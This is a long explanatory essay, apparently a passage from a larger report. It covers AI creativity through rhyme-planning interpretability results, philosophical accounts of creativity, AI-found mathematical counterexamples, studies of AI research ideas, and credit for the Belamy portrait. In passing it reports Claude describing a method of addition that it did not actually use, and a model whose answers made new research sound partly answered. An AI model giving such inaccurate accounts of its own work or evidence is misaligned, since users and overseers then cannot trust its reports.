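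*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the most negative result, from tests on four open models with at most 2.6 billion weights. In one of them, Jacopin injected "around" at the line break before the model wrote the last line of a poem. The word appeared at the start of the line in 703 of 720 attempts, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends on the poem's own rhyme. He then replaced all of that model's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. Jacopin had earlier reported replicating Anthropic's finding in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, but he corrected this in July 2026 because his intervention had worked just before the rhyme word, not at the line break.

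Jacopin doesn't consider his result a refutation, because his models are far smaller than Claude. Together, the experiments make it likely that some capable models sometimes plan a rhyme at the line break. Predicting one token at a time doesn't rule out such planning, but it doesn't guarantee it either.

### Whether a model can represent its output in advance

Philosophers who write about creativity often assume that a generative model has no representation of its output before producing it. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong defend machine creativity in *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026), but even they write that AI systems seem unable "to mentally represent (even approximately)" or desire their outputs beforehand.

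If a model represents an output when it contains a state that stands for that output and helps bring it about, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a counterexample to the claim. Its "rabbit" state was active before the line began, and changing that state changed the line. The state represented only one of the line's seven words, and "habit" was active alongside it, but the claim rules out even an approximate representation. A crime writer who starts a novel knowing only who the murderer is has also represented very little of it.

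The claim may still hold, depending on what "mentally" means. Someone could require a mental representation to mean something to the system that has it, or to be conscious, and the experiment doesn't show that the "rabbit" state met either requirement. Nor does it show that Claude wanted a rabbit in the poem. But the claim then needs a separate argument about meaning, consciousness or desire, because the way language models produce text no longer supports it. The rhyme experiment also doesn't test the claim for image generators, which work differently.

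### Spilled paint and praise

Representing a result in advance matters to this debate because many philosophers think creativity requires intentional agency, which usually means acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires. Under the standard definition, something only has to be new and valuable to be creative. Pearson and colleagues explain why many theorists find this definition too broad.

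The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone who walks through a studio and knocks over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful picture. The picture is original and valuable, but the person hasn't been creative, because it was made by luck. Gaut also denies that a tree is creative when it grows an elegant canopy, since a tree has no beliefs or desires.

Elliot Paul and Dustin Stokes argue that creativity requires intentional agency. They reason that to call people creative is to praise them, that praise is appropriate only for people who are responsible for what they did, and that responsibility requires intentional agency. They add that calling a sunset creative would seem nonsensical.

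Gaut's story is convincing about luck but less so about consciousness. In the studio, nobody consciously intended the picture, and nothing guided the paint towards it. Conscious intention and guidance are both missing, so the story can't show which of them creativity needs. A better test would be a case where a system guided something towards a result without consciously intending it. Claude's couplet may be such a case, because the model guided the line towards "rabbit" from the start, whether or not it was conscious of anything.

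The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan compares training a neural network to tuning a guitar to an open chord. The guitar sounds harmonious when someone strums it, and this is no accident, yet the guitar intends nothing. In his view, experience and genes have similarly tuned the songwriter Neil Young, whose songs may come from his subconscious without being flukes. Langland-Hassan therefore accepts that AI can be creative without intentional agency. He thinks the link between creativity and praise is a by-product of our habit of praising artists and the senselessness of praising a fluke.

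Paul and Stokes's argument is harder to answer because it requires responsibility, not just the absence of luck. But its starting point is doubtful. People also call the design of a torture device creative, and they may be acknowledging its ingenuity without giving its inventor moral credit.

Those who deny machine creativity can accept all the results of the rhyme experiment. The psychologist Mark Runco says that AI is only "pseudo-creative" because machines have no intentions, although people may attribute them to machines. A state that guides a line towards "rabbit" is not the conscious intention he requires. Lindsay Brainard, who also denies machine creativity, holds that creative work has to come from curiosity, and nothing in the couplet suggests that Claude was curious. The dispute is then over whether creativity requires conscious intention or curiosity. Tom McClelland, who accepts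 machine creativity, points out that its defenders can reply, without conceding anything, that agency doesn't require consciousness, but he expects this to end in stalemate.

Gaut's fuller account requires what he calls flair, which combines a relevant purpose, some skill or understanding, judgment in applying rules, and an ability to evaluate the work. In *AI Creativity*, the philosopher Alice Helliwell argues that AI can have flair. She argues that it can meet the purpose requirement because training shapes a system's output, so the output isn't pure luck. That seems insufficient, because a river's course isn't pure luck either, and a river has no purpose. The rhyme experiment is better evidence for something like a purpose, since it found that the model's earlier words served a particular end. Helliwell doesn't conclude that AI is creative, because it may still lack originality or full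 agency.

### Creativity as an ability

Pearson and colleagues propose dropping intentional agency as a requirement for creativity. They start from Langland-Hassan's tuning but find it insufficient, because a machine that painted one good picture and then broke down might only have been lucky, and one that kept painting the same picture would soon stop being original. In their view, to call something creative is to infer that its internal organization gives it an ability, so that it could produce new, valuable and surprising things repeatedly and not at random.

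Observers can infer this by seeing the system succeed many times, knowing that someone designed it for the task, or watching it adapt when it meets an obstacle. A stated intention is also good evidence, which is why intentions seem so important in humans, but it is never necessary. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but readers can still infer her ability because *Wuthering Heights* took planning and contains many smaller inventions.

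This explains the spilled paint well, since nobody would expect the visitor to repeat the feat, but it deals less well with praise. Pearson and his co-authors replace praise with approval, which they think people can give to an AI system without implying that it deserves credit. Paul and Stokes could answer that people approve of a reliable oven in the same way, and that this is not what they meant by calling someone creative.

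The paper also argues that a theory of creativity should fit the way people talk. It compares how often "creative AI" appears in Google's collection of digitized books and in a large collection of online news with how often "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" do. Use of "creative AI" rises sharply in the books from about 2017 and has also increased recently in the news.

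This is weak evidence, as the authors partly admit. Some of the writers they counted may have been denying that creative AI exists. The phrase can also name a kind of product, as "creative software" does, without implying that the product is creative. Writers mention AI of every kind far more often than they used to, so "creative AI" could become more common even if nobody had changed their mind about creativity. Both counts also stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they miss nearly everything written about it. Even a perfect count would only show how people use the word, and they could all be wrong.

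The ability account depends on evidence about how a system is organized inside, not on these counts. The rhyme experiment can help provide that evidence, because it lets researchers inspect some of what they would otherwise have to infer. Still, planning one rhyme is a small part of being able to write poems that are new and good.

Interpretability research also casts doubt on one proposed kind of evidence, a creator's explanation of how the work came about. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered correctly. One set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's account of how it wrote a poem could also be plausible but wrong.

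### Guidance, meaning and consciousness

Someone who says that Claude had the idea of ending the line with "rabbit" could be making any of three claims, which need different evidence: that a state inside the model guided the line, that this state meant something to Claude, or that Claude was conscious of it.

The right way to test whether a planned word guides a line is to intervene on the model's activations. Reading the word off the activations isn't enough, since the Llama model had the rhyme in its activations at the line break but didn't use it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, there is good evidence that the planned word guides the line, at least in the poems where the researchers found one.

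The "rabbit" state is connected to what rabbits do and to similar animals. Injecting it after a line about books led the model to write a line in which the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit", and a poem about rain ended with "a timid hare". If the state stood only for a string of letters, injecting it should produce that string and nothing more. Other features are also active across very different tasks. One that helps to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the publication year in a journal citation. States that a system can use in many ways resemble concepts more than stored phrases.

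All these connections could still come from text alone. They are good evidence of meaning if a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, but not if the theory of meaning behind the stochastic parrot argument is right.

Philosophers disagree about thoughts in language models for similar reasons. Arleen Salles and her co-authors, whom Pearson and colleagues quote, wrote in 2020 that nobody could plausibly attribute beliefs, desires or attitudes to the AI of the time. They described these as the causes of intentional action. Anthropic has since found an internal cause of that general kind, a state that represents a result and helps to produce it. Anyone who still refuses to call it a thought has to say what else a thought requires. Leonard Dung, Francis Rhys Ward and others are willing to attribute intentional agency to a goal-directed system, whether or not it is conscious. Their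 view is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but the rhyme experiment provides evidence of a mechanism as well as successful predictions to support it.

On that approach, we can reasonably call "rabbit" a small plan, or even a thought about how to end the line. It would be a very limited thought. The experiment gives no sign that Claude had reasons for preferring "rabbit" to "habit" or would have defended its choice.

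The experiment provides no direct evidence about consciousness. Opinion surveys don't help much either. Pearson and colleagues cite one in which most Americans did not believe that AI is conscious, but the respondents had no special way of finding out. Claude's mistaken account of the addition doesn't prove that it is unconscious, since people are also bad at explaining how they find a rhyme, although they can usually say which word they had in mind.

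Researchers could test Claude for this more modest kind of self-knowledge by injecting "green" at the line break and asking the model, before it writes the line, which word it plans to end it with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention earlier work by Lindsey in which models could sometimes report what researchers had injected into their activations. If Claude reliably answered "green", it would have some access to its own plan. The test would not show whether having that plan felt like anything to Claude.

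## The unit distance disproof and whether a model can have a new idea

Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" may count as a small thought, but nobody would call it a new idea. A stronger candidate came on May 20, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Mathematicians can investigate whether the proof contains a new idea by comparing its content with the earlier literature. Whether the model had an idea, in the sense of a mental event, is a separate question that depends partly on whether having one requires intention.

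### Points one unit apart

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If the points are in a row with unit spacing, there are n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing has about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbors and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Start with a grid of unit squares and pick a point. Another grid point lies at distance √65 from it if the steps across and up, squared and added, make 65. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², there are 16 such points, counting all directions. If the whole grid shrinks until √65 becomes 1, each point has 16 neighbors at distance one, which makes about 8n pairs. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways and give more neighbors, but they also need a larger grid. The number of pairs therefore grows only a little faster than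 n:

n^(1 + c / log log n)

Here c is a constant, and the fraction in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and he offered $500 for a proof or disproof. OpenAI's model produced a proof that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above 0. This disproves the conjecture because the shrinking fraction eventually falls below δ as n grows. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is small even for very large n, since n^0.014 is only about 25 for 10¹⁰⁰ points.

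### How the new construction works

Each grid point corresponds to a Gaussian integer, a number a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this number system, the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 factors as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from zero. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each additional prime that factors in this way doubles the number of choices. Erdős's method gets more unit distances by using more primes within one number system.

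The model's construction keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system instead. It uses number fields, which extend the fractions with further numbers such as square roots. The degree of a field measures how large the extension is. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a prime can split into f pairs of factors instead of one pair. With t such primes there are tf pairs, so there are 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each pair.

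In these larger systems, a combination of factors doesn't always correspond to an actual number. Number theorists sort the combinations into h classes, where h is the field's class number. By the pigeonhole principle, at least 2^(tf) / h combinations fall into the same class, and comparing them yields that many numbers of length one. Adding any of these numbers to a point gives another point one unit away.

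The whole numbers of such a field form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. The construction takes the lattice points in a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which puts them all in the plane. Roughly, there are n = A^f points, and each has B^f neighbors at distance one, where A and B stay the same as f grows. The number of neighbors is then a fixed power of n:

B^f = n^(log B / log A)

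If A were a million and B were 2, the number of pairs would grow about as fast as n^1.05. Any B above 1 is enough to disprove Erdős's conjecture.

Keeping B above 1 is the hard part, because larger fields usually have more classes and more thinly spread points. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the tools that solve this to earlier mathematicians. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of fields in which both effects stay under control. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split all the way up such a tower. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument, but they needed it to produce only one number, while the new proof needs many.

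The model wrote the mathematics in a single attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding assistant to improve the presentation. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. The nine outside mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks* then verified and simplified the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line version in Lean, a proof-checking language. That version relies on two older theorems without proving them.

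### Where the mathematicians located the idea

Mathematicians had already used the towers of fields to design codes and pack spheres. Those problems involve many dimensions from the start, so a many-dimensional lattice is a natural tool for them. According to Alon and colleagues, the new step was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about the flat plane.

Sawin explains why people could easily miss this. The most natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed field and let the region grow. Sawin calculated that this gives Erdős's old bound again for any field. A mathematician who tried it would see no sign that the choice of field matters, and so no reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of raising the degree but found it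 "a very scary dynamic", with too many quantities to track at once.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, thinks a disproof depended on several unlikely conditions. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough about towers of fields to finish. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who studied the proof could have found a counterexample themselves in the same amount of time. But she adds that nobody would have had a reason to assemble those experts without the model's proof.

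They differed more over how to describe the achievement. Arul Shankar wrote that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads mathematical work at OpenAI, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Both can be right, because someone can have a new idea about how to use old tools. Wood believes experts could have found the construction, but it was still new because they hadn't.

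### Ten problems that already had answers

Seven months earlier, OpenAI staff had made a much weaker claim to originality. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then the company's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, which Bloom's website had listed as open because he didn't know of the papers.

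According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, an earlier post by Sellke had correctly described the problems as "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved" and later deleted his post. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers had repeated the claim.

GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that the person who maintained the list had missed. Such papers can be hard to find because they may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős or using his wording. But the mathematical ideas were already in the papers.

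The episode suggests a two-step test for originality, which is to search earlier work for the output and then ask what it adds to the closest match. The ten solutions fail the first step. The unit distance proof passes, because the experts who traced its ingredients through the literature did not find the argument itself. It adds a theorem that most specialists had believed false, and a new use for towers of fields. Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about the problem and answered "a moderated yes". It showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than they had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

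A search can never prove that the record contains no earlier result, so the first step depends on how well people search. Using a chatbot for the search can also lead to the opposite mistake from the one in Weil's post, which is to take new work for old. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked to judge whether the questions had been studied, GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98 percent of them as unstudied, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers said so plainly. The rest made the questions sound partly answered.

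### The reply that it is only recombination

The main ingredients of the disproof came from human papers, so a critic can accept that nobody had published the proof and still say that the model only recombined human work. But human proofs are built the same way, and hardly any of them would count as new ideas by that standard. Daniel Litt compares the disproof with Zeev Dvir's short proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's of the sensitivity conjecture. Dvir used polynomials and Huang used matrices, both of which every mathematician already knew, and nobody concludes that they had no ideas.

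A narrower and more interesting version of the reply is that people sometimes invent a concept or a theory, while models only connect things that people have already invented. The mathematician Timothy Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He expected a proof to need a major new idea, and spent an evening wondering whether it might soon "be all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had found a counterexample. The disproof doesn't refute the narrower reply, since it created no new theory. But most published mathematics creates no new theory either, and Gowers would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

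Gowers also suggests measuring how much of an idea a proof needs by the length of the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. His first two hints for the disproof are to look for a counterexample and to generalize Erdős's grid. On Sawin's advice, he adds a third, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. More might be needed, but he guesses that the full list would be fairly short. He thinks an expert would have needed a longer list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a related Erdős problem, which brought several surprising tools into geometry. Comparing hint lists is thus a way to distinguish the two proofs, even though "recombination" describes both.

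### The reply that it is only search

The hint measure also shows how far blind search could get. Someone who lacks a k-bit hint can try all 2^k possible hints instead. For 10 bits that means 1,024 attempts, which a machine can manage, but for 40 bits it means about a trillion. A machine that can make many attempts quickly can therefore do without some insight, but only if the missing hints are short.

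Patience probably did matter. Shankar read the model's written reasoning and found that the model ran quickly through a vast range of ideas, mostly trying to build a counterexample, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. OpenAI had also given the model a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. Wood warns that a single success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

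Another system later found much the same approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a program that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through 15 rounds of exploration without internet access, carrying failed attempts and partial results forward each time. The resulting 22-page draft had the same central design as OpenAI's solution. The researchers ran the program after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew that the conjecture was false. The result still suggests that more than one model could find the idea, as we would expect if the hints were short.

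Blind search is a much worse explanation for a second counterexample, announced in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, each given by a polynomial in the inputs. The one-variable case is easy to prove. If a polynomial's slope is the same everywhere and isn't zero, its graph is a sloping straight line, so no two inputs give the same output. With more variables, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. The conjecture was that if this determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map can always reverse the original.

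Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, which he then posted, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input can't be recovered from that output. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker. They note that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

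The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that anyone can check the example quickly but that finding it by brute force looks highly unlikely. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. A general polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so even three such polynomials have far fewer coefficients to adjust than conditions to meet.

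Tao's count rules out trying coefficients at random, but not a search guided by knowledge of which structures are promising. Tao doesn't say in his post how Fable arrived at the map. Human mathematicians also try many approaches and drop most of them, and what they call insight is partly knowing which approaches to try, so a guided search wouldn't distinguish Fable from them.

The map also shows that a new result can arrive without a new idea. The formula passed the test of originality as soon as Alpöge posted it, but on its own it looked like what Tao calls "a massive miracle", and the idea that explained it came later. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a cubic with three different linear factors can arise in three ways, depending on which factor was the linear one. This is why three points share one output. One step still seems miraculous to Tao, who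 can verify it by calculation but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

### Systems that learn from their own attempts

The phrase "derived from human works" also implies that a system learned only from human works. AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned only partly from them. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In its second game against Lee, it played a move that turned out to be excellent, though its own network had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose it.

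AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used no human games. Its programmers gave it a learning method and the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and it began by playing at random. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations. Training then adjusted its network to predict which moves the search had selected and who had won. AlphaZero later beat leading programs in all three games.

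AlphaZero also rediscovered many chess openings that people had played for centuries. Those openings would fail the first step of the originality test, although AlphaZero had not copied them. The test therefore shows whether an idea is new to the world, but to tell whether a system copied the idea, one has to know how the system learned.

Like AlphaGo, current reasoning models learn first from human examples and then from their own attempts. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model, R1-Zero, without the usual fine-tuning on worked examples, going straight from human text to the model's own attempts.

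OpenAI describes the unit distance model only as a general-purpose reasoning model, so outsiders can't say how much of its skill came from each kind of training. Its knowledge of number fields must have come from human mathematics. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks, based on the written reasoning, that the model used Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work, and he asks whether they had expected an AI to derive headline results from it. The proof relies on more specific sources than a patch mosaic does, since thousands of photographs could supply the same edge of a cheek. "Derived from human works" fairly describes the proof's ingredients, but it leaves out the step that no human work contained.

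The model's paper did not properly cite several closely related earlier works. Wood notes that when a human author omits such a reference, colleagues assume that the author didn't know the work and reached the idea independently. They can't assume this about a model trained on nearly everything. She wants mathematicians to agree on rules for citation, which is a separate issue from who should be named as the author of such a result.

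### Research ideas on request

Proposed experiments can't be checked automatically the way proofs can, so researchers have asked experts to judge AI-generated research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 specialists in language technology to write one idea each. They had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics, and used a language model to put all the proposals in the same writing style. Reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from the AI rated its ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, against 4.84 for the human ones. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

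The specialists probably didn't submit their best ideas. Most of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The AI system mostly repeated itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it produced per topic remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates.

More seriously, an idea can seem novel to a reviewer who doesn't know the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts examined 50 AI-generated documents: 36 new proposals made with Si and colleagues' method, four that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers from another system, The AI Scientist. In 12 of the 50 (24 percent), the experts found that the method closely matched existing work or borrowed a large part of it without credit,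 and the source papers' authors confirmed this. Including cases where those authors couldn't be reached, the figure was 36 percent. One of Si and colleagues' published examples proposed a "resonance graph" that corresponded to an earlier paper's weighted adjacency matrix.

This repeats the October episode on a smaller scale, with old content under a new name. But Gupta and Pruthi didn't have their experts examine human-written proposals under the same instructions. People also reinvent methods and overlook earlier papers, so the study doesn't show that AI proposals borrow more than human ones. The experts were also told to expect plagiarism, which may have influenced them, and in four cases the source papers' authors lowered a similarity score by at least two points on the five-point scale.

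In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up the first study by testing whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and new reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human, idea only | Human, carried out | AI, idea only | AI, carried out |
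|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the AI ideas had looked better on paper than they were.

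All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier. One follow-up, *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), found that some systems that break the task into steps scored about 4.2 out of 5 for novelty. But only six experts took part, and nobody searched directly for borrowed material, so the study can't refute Gupta and Pruthi's findings.

Another follow-up, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026), gives the recombination reply some support. For each of 11,683 published papers, the researchers identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired it. They then gave summaries of those works to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared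 with 12 percent of the human ideas. The models were instructed to look for gaps across the supplied papers, which may have encouraged this. Still, the result suggests that these models combine lines of work more readily than human researchers, who more often set out to explain a failure or measure something.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 percent as well as the papers matched one another. They often shared a paper's problem but rarely its method. A low match doesn't by itself count against an idea, since the unit distance construction would have matched nothing. So 11 reviewers also rated 192 documents without being told their source. Proposals that matched no paper scored 47 out of 100 for expected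 success, while papers that matched no proposal scored 72. The reviewers suspected AI in 86 percent of their reviews of proposals, which may have lowered the proposals' scores. The study also included none of the strongest models.

These weak averages are compatible with the mathematical results. OpenAI announced a proof that had passed checking, whereas the studies mostly scored untested proposals. In mathematics, a model's bad ideas matter little if a reliable check can identify the good one. Checking each proposal in Si and colleagues' follow-up took a researcher about a hundred hours.

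## Credit and authorship for two machine-made pictures

People can agree that a picture or a proof is new and still disagree about who should get the credit for it. Two pictures have led to especially clear disputes. An art collective and an auction house presented one as the work of an algorithm, and it sold for more than 40 times its estimate. A computer scientist named his own machine as the author of the other and lost any chance of a copyright in it.

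### A portrait signed with a formula

*Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* (2018) shows a blurred, portly man in a dark coat, a member of a fictional family. Obvious, a collective of three friends in Paris, made it with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator than a diffusion model. A GAN has two networks: a generator that turns random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator that estimates the probability that a picture came from the training collection. Hugo Caselles-Dupré, the技术 lead of Obvious, explained in the Christie's article *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence* that the group trained its GAN on 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century.

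Where a painter would sign, the canvas has a formula in ink:

min_G max_D  E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real portrait, z is a list of random numbers, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from it, and D is the discriminator's estimate. E is an average. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives a real portrait 0.9 and a generated one 0.2, that pair contributes log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator can only guess and gives both 0.5, the pair's contribution falls to about −1.39.

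The formula is an odd signature because it identifies a method but not who used it. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues published it in 2014, and it applies equally well to a GAN that makes pictures of bedrooms.

Christie's expected the portrait to sell for $7,000 to $10,000, according to Art & Object's *Christie's to Auction Artwork Created by an Algorithm* (2018). It sold for $432,500 on October 25, 2018. Christie's told readers that the portrait "is not the product of a human mind", and Obvious had used the motto "creativity isn't only for humans".

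### The people behind the algorithm

Robbie Barrat, then a 19-year-old artist, pointed out that with a GAN a person chooses the training pictures, designs the network, trains it and selects from the results. Caselles-Dupré largely agreed when Bailey (2018), in *The AI Art at Christie's Is Not What You Think*, asked him about the publicity. He called the publicity "clumsy communication" from a time when nobody was paying attention, and said the program would be really impressive if it were a robot with a human-like mind, but it wasn't.

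Barrat had a personal interest in the matter because he had put online his code for generating portraits with a GAN and a program for collecting paintings from WikiArt. Obvious admitted using the collecting program. The New York Times' *A.I. Portrait at Christie's Hits 40 Times Estimate* reports that Obvious also told The Verge it had used Barrat's code but modified it. Unless the changes were only to settings, that is hard to reconcile with Bailey's interview, in which Caselles-Dupré acknowledged that the collective had written no code.

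Barrat suspected that Obvious had used the network he had trained. Smithsonian Magazine's *Christie’s Is First to Sell Art Made by Artificial Intelligence* reports that Tom White, an academic who also makes AI art, generated portraits with Barrat's model and found them "suspiciously close" to the one at Christie's. The resemblance makes heavy borrowing likely but doesn't prove Barrat's suspicion, since Obvious could have got similar faces by using his code to train its own network on paintings from the same website.

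According to Fortune (2018), Barrat's license allowed others to use the code, but he had asked Obvious for credit when he saw the pictures for sale. He told Bailey that he didn't care much about getting more credit, because others had experimented with GANs years earlier. He minded more that an uninspired picture was getting the attention that better AI artists deserved. Obvious publicly thanked both Goodfellow and Barrat after the sale. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) notes that neither Goodfellow nor Barrat received any of the money. It also names Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala, who developed the particular type of GAN, but nobody in the dispute spoke for the painters of the 15,000 portraits.

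Caselles-Dupré told Christie's that the artist was the machine if the word means whoever creates the image, but Obvious if it means whoever has the vision and wants to share a message. He added that the machine certainly hadn't wanted to put emotions into the pictures. Obvious received the proceeds, although the publicity relied on the idea that the machine was the artist.

### An experiment on agents and tools

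Epstein and colleagues tested whether describing an AI system as an agent changes how people assign credit and blame. They made up a story in which an artist uses software to add a ghost to a news photograph. The ghost is a composite of pictures that thousands of people have uploaded to a website. A technologist created the software, and a curator chooses one of the resulting pictures and takes it to auction. Some participants read that the picture sold for $400,000, and others read that it broke copyright law and led to a fine of the same amount.

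In the first study, 127 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated how responsible everyone in the story was, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated how smart the software was and how much it felt, anticipated and planned what happened. Those who scored the software above the median on these questions gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the rest. But they also gave higher responsibility ratings to the technologist and to the people who had uploaded pictures, so some of them may just prefer high numbers on any scale.

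The second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning 320 people to one of two versions of the story. In one, the software was a tool called ImageBrush that carried out the artist's simple commands. In the other, it was a neural network called SARA that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" with minor help from the artist. The participants rated everyone's responsibility again and divided the $400,000 award or fine among the four human roles, since the software can't receive money.

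The paper reports the differences between the two groups as t values, which depend on the number of participants. If the groups were about equal in size, 2t/√320 converts each t value into standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers vary.

| Effect of describing the software as an agent | t (size) | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| More responsibility for the software | 2.59 | 0.29 |
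| Less responsibility for the artist | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| More responsibility for the technologist | 3.16 | 0.35 |
| Less of the award or fine for the artist | 5.37 | 0.60 |
| More of the award or fine for the technologist | 4.38 | 0.49 |

These effects are moderate. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.38 means a random reader of the tool story would hold the artist more responsible than a random reader of the agent story about 60 percent of the time. The p value printed for the software's responsibility, 0.0004, must be a mistake, because on the one-sided test the researchers evidently used, a t of 2.59 corresponds to a p value of about 0.005, which is still significant.

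When the AI was described as an agent, participants shifted responsibility from the artist to the technologist rather than excusing everyone involved. If the same thing happened with the Belamy portrait, Obvious's own slogan led the public to give Obvious less credit and Goodfellow more. The money still went to the seller.

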